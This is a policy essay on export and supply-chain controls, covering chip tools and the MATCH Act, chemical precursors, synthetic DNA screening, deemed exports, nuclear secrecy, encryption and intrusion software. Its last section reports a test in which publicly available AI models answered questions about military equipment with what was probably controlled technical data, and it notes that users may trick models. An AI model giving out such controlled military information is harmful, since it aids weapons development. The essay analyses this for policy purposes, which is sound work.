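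Critics reply that the controls created the rivals they were meant to hold back. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer the better foreign tools, so local suppliers had few chances to improve theirs. Once foreign tools could be cut off at any time, chipmakers had a reason to test even mediocre domestic ones. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of any new capacity. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that further limits would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He could be right even though ASML would lose sales under such limits.

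China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment well before the controls. It set up a large state chip fund in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. The controls made this effort more urgent and brought Chinese equipment makers more customers.

Both sides may be right about different machines. Chinese toolmakers had nearly caught up in etching, so a ban on foreign tools gave them customers and delayed them only briefly. They were very far behind in EUV lithography, and neither money nor guaranteed customers has yet produced a usable machine. This would favour controlling a short list of equipment, mainly lithography machines and their parts. But a short list only works if the allies who make that equipment enforce the controls, and the largest recent dispute has been about that enforcement.

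### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make the allies' rules as strict as the American ones. The bill would also write the controls into law, so that a president could not trade them away in negotiations with China.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories the controls would cover. Diplomats would meanwhile press the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, officials would have to certify for each country that it had adopted them or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's equipment.

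The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, including those ASML is now allowed to sell to China. It also covers any equipment that China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make for themselves. Equipment would count as something they can make only if their own producers could meet 75% of their combined demand, with tools that chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use as the market leader's. This is a foreign availability test like those CoCom's members argued about, but it doesn't count supply from allies, because the bill is meant to bind them too. Factories that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

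The servicing provision may matter more than the ban on sales. American toolmakers currently cannot service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. The Senate bill would require a licence for such work and instruct officials to deny applications. It defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

The House of Representatives softened its own bill within weeks. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that a new draft had dropped many restrictions, including a countrywide ban on one type of etching tool, and no longer required officials to refuse servicing licences. The draft kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, and in June its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill (House Rules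 Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Provision | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Exports to covered factories | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| Servicing in covered factories | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence |
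| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House and Senate versions differ in substance, especially on servicing, although ChinaTalk called them identical in substance. The House text is also unclear about servicing. It requires only a licence, yet officials would have to certify each year that they judged servicing requests by "the same standard" as exports, which carry a presumption of refusal.

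The sponsors argue that the current arrangement penalises American companies without cutting off China's supply. Senate Democrats said the act would apply the same controls to the United States and its allies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and use multi-patterning to make advanced chips with them. It thinks ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some Republicans also worried about new sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned in April that ASML planned to ship more DUV machines to China as early as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

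It is uncertain how fast the machines would fail. Some experts told ChinaTalk that they would all stop within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for the chipmakers. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from ASML's Californian subsidiary or Gigaphoton of Japan, and ChinaTalk could not tell whether the bill would stop those deliveries. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might fill the gap. The June amendment seems to reflect this problem, since it directs officials to consider light sources, lasers and optics as possible chokepoints in their own right.

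A long deadline also gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, as they did in 2023 and 2024. Both texts mention this risk, and an official who wanted to extend the deadline would have to explain what the government was doing about stockpiling.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the principle of measures that reach beyond American borders, which a foreign ministry spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Both remarks appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media article that makes the same complaint. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of coercing other countries into "its technological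 blockade". In April China also issued regulations that allow it to retaliate against foreign laws of this kind, so ASML could face penalties from either the United States or China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The United States has lost a dispute like this before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act would go better because the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and because the pipeline mattered more to Europe than sales of chip tools do. ASML also depends on American parts, and the pipeline's builders could more easily escape such dependence,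 at least once they had the equipment.

The bill gained political support in late 2026 amid a controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of AI chips to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report shared by Senator Banks' office in July, had said that the Senate's defence bill would include it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

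The MATCH Act might still be left out of that package. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and needed amending first, which could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill.

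## Supplier checks on precursor chemicals and synthetic DNA

Export officials can look closely at lithography machine sales because there are so few. They can't do that for chemicals or pieces of DNA, which companies sell cheaply in thousands of small orders, so governments ask the seller to do much of the checking. The seller has to find out who the customer is, keep records, report suspicious orders and refuse a sale that looks dangerous. In banking, these duties are called "know your customer" rules, and some AI proposals would extend them to sellers of computing power. Such rules can put careful sellers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and lose some sales to careless competitors.

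### Chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, largely by how much ordinary industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin. A member country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

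Member countries declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above set amounts, and international inspectors visit some of them. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the convention. The same ban applies to Schedule 2 chemicals, with minor exceptions. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries if the buyer's government certifies the end use.

The Australia Group is older and less formal. It first met in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and governments realised that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Members require export licences for a common list of precursors (chemicals used to make other chemicals), equipment, pathogens and toxins, and tell one another about the sales they refuse.

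Export control lists do not restrict domestic purchases. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought most of its chemicals in Japan.

Drug laws deal with domestic sales more directly. In the United States, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required distributors of listed chemicals to keep records and report to the authorities. According to the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, the act also prohibits suppliers from providing these chemicals if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the chemicals will be used to make illegal drugs. US export law has a similar knowledge test.

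### Methamphetamine in 1995

Methamphetamine looked like a good candidate for this kind of control because relatively few factories produce its key precursors. A small illegal laboratory can make the drug, but making the precursors requires a complex, large-scale industrial process.

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that had reportedly provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the US. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the shutdown as a natural experiment. They tracked the drug's price and purity, and hospital, treatment and arrest records, before and after the shutdown, relying heavily on California data.

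| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
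| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

It is hard to think of another explanation for so many sudden changes in different agencies' records. The recovery is harder to interpret, because the study had no comparison group that escaped the shutdown. Dobkin and Nicosia acknowledged this problem in a later paper with Weinberg, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). They warn that estimates based mainly on changes over time reveal little about how long an intervention's effects last if the drug market or national policy changes afterwards. They also think the 1995 disruption was among the largest and most abrupt in any rich country in forty years, so it may be a poor guide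 to what ordinary enforcement achieves.

Even so, halving hospital admissions for part of a year is a considerable benefit. It didn't last because producers could still get the same ingredients from other sources. The 1988 law had regulated bulk powder but not finished medicines, and Congress extended the rules in 1993, 1996 and 2000. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers responded to each federal law by turning to a source that was still unregulated, and many ended up using ordinary cold medicine.

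### The cold-medicine laws

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of these medicines. Shops had to limit how much each customer could buy and keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most states also required customers to show identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. A federal law then imposed similar rules nationwide.

Because states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had introduced a law with states that had not yet done so, which the 1995 study could not do. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Total domestic production fell less, by about 25%, because the laws affected small laboratories most.

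Consumption, however, did not measurably change. The researchers had no good monthly survey of drug use, so they relied on workplace drug tests and hospital toxicology tests, and found no significant effect in either. They also found no rise in the quality-adjusted price and no change in drug arrests. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and the Drug Enforcement Administration reported rising imports from Mexico at about that time.

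The laws still did some good by reducing the number of illegal laboratories, which leave toxic waste. But they inconvenienced people buying cold medicine at every pharmacy without noticeably reducing methamphetamine use. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes a less welcome substitution in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the trade. After the country regulated precursors, organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved, and non-fatal poisonings did not clearly decline.

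The contrast between the two American episodes suggests that it matters where in the supply chain a government intervenes. In 1995 officials removed two large suppliers at once, which affected the whole market. The later laws applied to thousands of shops, and by then another country could supply the finished drug. In both cases, millions of paying users gave traffickers a reason to find a replacement.

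### DNA made to order

Biologists routinely buy DNA by sending the sequence they want to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, among other things, but someone could also order genetic material from a dangerous virus.

Before starting production, a company that screens synthetic DNA orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher. If either check raises a concern, staff may ask for more information. A company that refuses an order may also alert the authorities, according to *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper from NSCEB, a US congressional commission on biotechnology.

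DNA synthesis companies began checking orders voluntarily. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a fragment of the smallpox genome too short to be harmful. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that several firms responded by forming consortia to agree on common checks, partly because they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong.

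The cost of screening was a problem from the start. Under the most careful procedure, human experts reviewed any worrying match, but falling DNA prices left little money to pay them. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper system that automatically compared orders with a continually updated list of worrying sequences, without expert review. Critics said it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers dropped it within months. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen both orders and customers.

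The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest, but points out that companies that skip it gain an advantage over those that don't. That may explain why large DNA companies have asked Congress to regulate them.

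Customer checks should work better for DNA than for cold medicine. Most DNA buyers belong to a university or company that a seller can verify, and hardly anyone wants to misuse the product, so there is no mass demand to finance a black market. Epstein and colleagues also mention experts who stress that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process. But a single missed DNA order could in principle contribute to a pandemic, whereas a drug policy that stops only half the supply can still halve the harm for a while.

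*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint against engineered pandemics. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it, and only a few providers and countries make the more complex kinds. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Its argument that partial coverage could work assumes that outsiders don't know which providers screen.

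### The 2026 US policy

The United States first tried to make screening more than voluntary by setting conditions on research funding. A 2024 White House framework was due to require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screened, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the resulting uncertainty about which standards applied.

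The replacement finally appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. It again works through the buyer. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

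- put every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through an approved screening system;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Suppliers previously attested to their own compliance. The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the screening standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening systems. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The supplier list will help scientists follow the rules, but it will also remove some of the uncertainty that IFP considers useful.

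Institutions have strong reasons to comply, because a violation can end their funding immediately and bar them from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST may not have the means to do all this, since its duties depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy as saying that the agency has a lot to do in little time without guaranteed funding. Endy still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Officials who rely on a seller's unverified claims can be misled, as they were by Toshiba Machine's false licence applications.

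The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Federally funded organisations make up an estimated three-quarters or so of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, though no official figures exist. Many suppliers may therefore screen everyone, since running two systems could be awkward. A supplier with only privately funded customers does not have this reason to screen. A future president could also revise the policy, as Trump did with the last one.

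### Bills to cover every buyer

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every provider that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and tests in which officials try to catch lapses, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in *Open Letter* (2026), published by GEN.

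NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Pending bills expire when the present Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The combined law would also cover resellers, machine manufacturers and sales to foreign customers.

An American law could affect sellers well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and think that rules for everyone selling to that market could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. This assumes that foreign providers would screen all their customers, not just American ones. The European Union is considering its own mandate, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national screening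 rules, although large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that mandatory checks could favour large companies, which can more easily afford them.

### Desktop synthesisers

All these rules become harder to enforce if scientists make DNA themselves instead of ordering it. Desktop machines called benchtop synthesisers already let them do so, and IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* describes the machines as increasingly powerful. They could greatly speed up legitimate research, but they could also replace a fairly small group of sellers, who see every order, with many machines in private laboratories.

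The 2026 policy is meant to build the seller's check into the machine. A new synthesiser sold to a federally funded laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a stricter version of the relocation locks on machine tools, because each job needs permission. The rule does not cover synthesisers already in use, an omission that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects to in 王's article. According to the article, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

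Supplies for desktop DNA synthesisers may offer another point of control. According to Rossa's *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2026), the Australia Group lists some of these machines but not the chemicals they consume. Rossa surveyed eleven families of machines and found that the easy-to-use models capable of making longer DNA all depend on proprietary supplies. If that remains true, a manufacturer could keep checking its customers long after selling the machine, because they would still need its supplies, much as ASML's customers keep needing its parts. The manufacturer would lose this leverage if other companies began selling compatible supplies.

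Supporters of DNA screening are unsure how long it will remain effective. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they welcome the new policy as a big step but say that advances in biotechnology and AI mean many current screening methods may need strengthening. They are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust than they had hoped, and are starting a programme on other controls, including checks by research contractors and automated laboratories. They also think desktop synthesisers must be secured, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on that full-time.

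## Controls on know-how, from deemed exports to published code

Knowledge is harder to control than a chemical, a machine or a length of DNA because the person who passes it on still has it. When Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, Urenco still had the originals. Governments have nevertheless tried to license the sharing of know-how, keep it secret from the start, and stop people from publishing it.

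### How export law covers know-how

Export officials use the term "intangible technology transfer" for passing on controlled know-how without shipping goods. An engineer can do it by emailing a drawing, training a customer's staff or giving a foreign colleague a password.

American law has two sets of export control rules, and both cover information as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how they differ, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* compares their exclusions for public information.

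| | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | State |
| Main subject | Dual-use items | Military items |
| Controlled know-how | "Technology": information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item | "Technical data": information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a military item |
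| Sharing with allies | Often needs no licence | Nearly always needs approval |
| Public information | Exempt if it is publicly available and people may freely pass it on | Exempt if it came out through listed channels, such as bookshops and public libraries |

Both sets of rules also apply to conversations inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled information with a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an American who discusses controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt. A company or university therefore has to know the nationality of everyone who can open a controlled file.

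An exclusion for fundamental research exempts most university science from these rules. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American campuses and pressed universities to restrict foreign visitors and conference papers. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of Western technology, but very little of it through open science.

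President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, settled the policy. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to industrial development or proprietary research. The results were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any research it wanted to keep secret. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive two months after the attacks of September 2001.

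The exclusion depends on the freedom to publish. A laboratory can lose the exclusion by accepting a contract that lets the sponsor block publication or bar foreign researchers from the data.

### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones with plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. A company that grew out of the university held the contract and subcontracted work to Roth's laboratory. Export controls applied to the project's data.

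Two of Roth's graduate students worked on the project, one from China and one from Iran. Under the original plan, an American student would handle the controlled data and the Chinese student would do other work, but this separation did not last. In 2006 Roth also took project documents on a trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him about them, and he had another paper emailed to him there.

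Roth argued that the data was not yet military and that he had not known it was on the Munitions List, the ITAR's list of controlled items. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. The appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the list.

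The case gave other universities a strong reason to check who was working on their military contracts. However, it is poor evidence that deemed-export rules keep technology from foreign governments, because the offence was releasing the data without a licence and prosecutors did not have to show that China or Iran had gained anything.

### Secrecy by default

American physicists kept nuclear research secret before their government did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold papers that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Probably the most important of these papers reported that graphite absorbed few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. A handful of people had kept a valuable result from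 an enemy who was looking for it, although the German programme had other problems and the paper might not have changed the outcome.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this secrecy into law. It created a category called Restricted Data for information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

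In 1979 the government tried to apply this rule to a journalist. Howard Morland had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to print his article. The government asked a court to stop it, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war, which no later ruling could undo.

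The injunction held for about six months. During that time, people helping the defence found similar information in reports that officials had declassified by mistake and left on open library shelves at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September, and the government abandoned the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

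No higher court ruled on the case, so it remains unclear whether the government can enforce secrecy by default against people who use only public sources. Publication did less harm than the government feared. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, and any country that tried would first have needed fissile material and a working atomic bomb.

Mark and Scher explain that American courts presume such a ban on publication, known as a prior restraint, to be unconstitutional. The government has to show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect any scheme to classify AI research to face the same test.

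Leaks are also hard to punish because a public trial can confirm the secret or expose more of it, so officials often prefer to handle leaks internally. When they do prosecute, they tend to use the Espionage Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, had shared Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

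### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Cryptography, the science of codes, had no born-secret rule. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long been able to count on few outsiders doing serious work in the field. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key.

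In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote as a private citizen to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. He warned that authors who presented cryptography papers at international meetings might be breaking arms-export law. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at a conference that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented their papers himself because, unlike them, he had a permanent job.

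The next year the government tried using a law that lets it keep patent applications secret. It issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and to a group of inventors in Seattle. After protests, it withdrew both orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part and the agency seldom objected, so the review probably kept very little out of print. Academic cryptography grew rapidly during the 1980s.

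Secrecy lasted much longer when few people knew the secret and all of them had a reason to keep it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. But the secret had lost most of its value by 1977, because American academics had found the same ideas independently.

IBM kept another discovery out of the public literature for longer. In 1974, while designing what became the American encryption standard, its researchers found a powerful method of attack, later called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after discussions with the NSA, did not publish the method. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it about sixteen years later. In the meantime, the standard protected banks and other users against an attack they did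 not know about.

### Encryption as a munition

The United States put encryption on its munitions list in 1954, alongside tanks and missiles. As a result, software companies in the early 1990s could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trying every value. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days with about 120 computers.

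Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which soon spread across the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996, but a conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation. The export rules also exempted printed matter, so PGP's supporters later printed its source code (the version of a program that people write and read) as a book, carried it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

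Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper and the source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export the relevant chapter of his textbook on paper without a licence, but would need one to export it in electronic form.

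A district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 1999. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in Junger's case in 2000, but added that courts should also consider what the code does when it runs. Neither case produced a final ruling against the export rules. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear Bernstein's case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

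Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train an AI model but not its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Engineers discuss algorithms with one another, whereas weights give instructions to a machine. They reasonably compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected, because Bernstein's case did not involve any, although Mark and Scher say the court refused to protect it.

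The government relaxed the encryption rules largely for commercial reasons. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American firms were losing business. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption but let the authorities read messages with a court order. It dropped the plan after strong opposition. In 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. In January 2000 it removed most restrictions on retail products and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

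The controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market software for much of the 1990s, which may have helped American intelligence agencies. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The attack, called FREAK, also worked against American users, whom the export rules were not meant to affect.

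### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, added hacking tools to its control list. Companies such as Gamma in Europe and Hacking Team in Italy had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to extract data or run outside commands.

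The drafters controlled the equipment and software for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because that would have made victims exporters whenever they took an infected laptop across a border.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused most of the trouble. To get a flaw fixed, a security researcher often has to show the software's maker how an attacker could exploit it, and this explanation might count as controlled technology. The United States proposed its own version of the rule in May 2015, and Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Researchers from several countries often work on the same flaw, and under the deemed-export rule two colleagues in one office might need permission to discuss it. That autumn Hewlett-Packard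 withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because it could not be sure of meeting the legal requirements.

The Commerce Department did not adopt its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the software controls to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

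Commercial spyware is a better target for export control than a published program because its makers sell it to identifiable customers and keep supporting it. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales outside Europe. But a licence requirement does little to prevent misuse if the government approves the sale. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that then used it against journalists.

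### Model weights, model outputs and safety tests

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider rule on AI chips. Someone who steals or buys a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or adapt it for other purposes. The new control required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but did not apply to published weights.

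The exemption for published weights avoided a hopeless attempt to recall them but left a large gap. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that people can use open-source software without any transaction, so rules that apply to transactions do not cover it. In May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. There is therefore no evidence of whether the rule's control on weights would have worked.

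A model might provide controlled information in an answer, so someone who wants that information may not need the model's weights. Just Security argues that existing law already covers such answers, because the definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, an American legal organisation, asked publicly available models from four leading US developers direct questions about several types of military equipment. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled technical data in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were accurate.

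Just Security gives several reasons why the exclusion for published information may not apply, even if developers argue that the models learned from public documents. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, some of its training data may not meet the legal definition of public information, and a private answer to one user is not publication.

The law is also unclear about who exports the information when a user in China obtains it from an American model. An analysis in Just Security argues that the most defensible answer is the company that runs the model, since it controls access and safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. But a company cannot reliably determine users' locations or nationalities, and classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours. Blocking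 every subject on the control lists would make the model useless for much of engineering. Neither department had issued authoritative guidance when the analysis was published.

The deemed-export rule also covers some uses of AI inside the company that built it. Models used internally may have fewer safeguards than released ones, and many of the staff who use them are foreign nationals. Just Security recommends technology control plans like those at universities and defence contractors, with logs of employees' model use, staff screening and audits. But because the deemed-export rule depends on an employee's nationality and on what the model reveals, an American citizen could use the same model to automate AI research without making an export.

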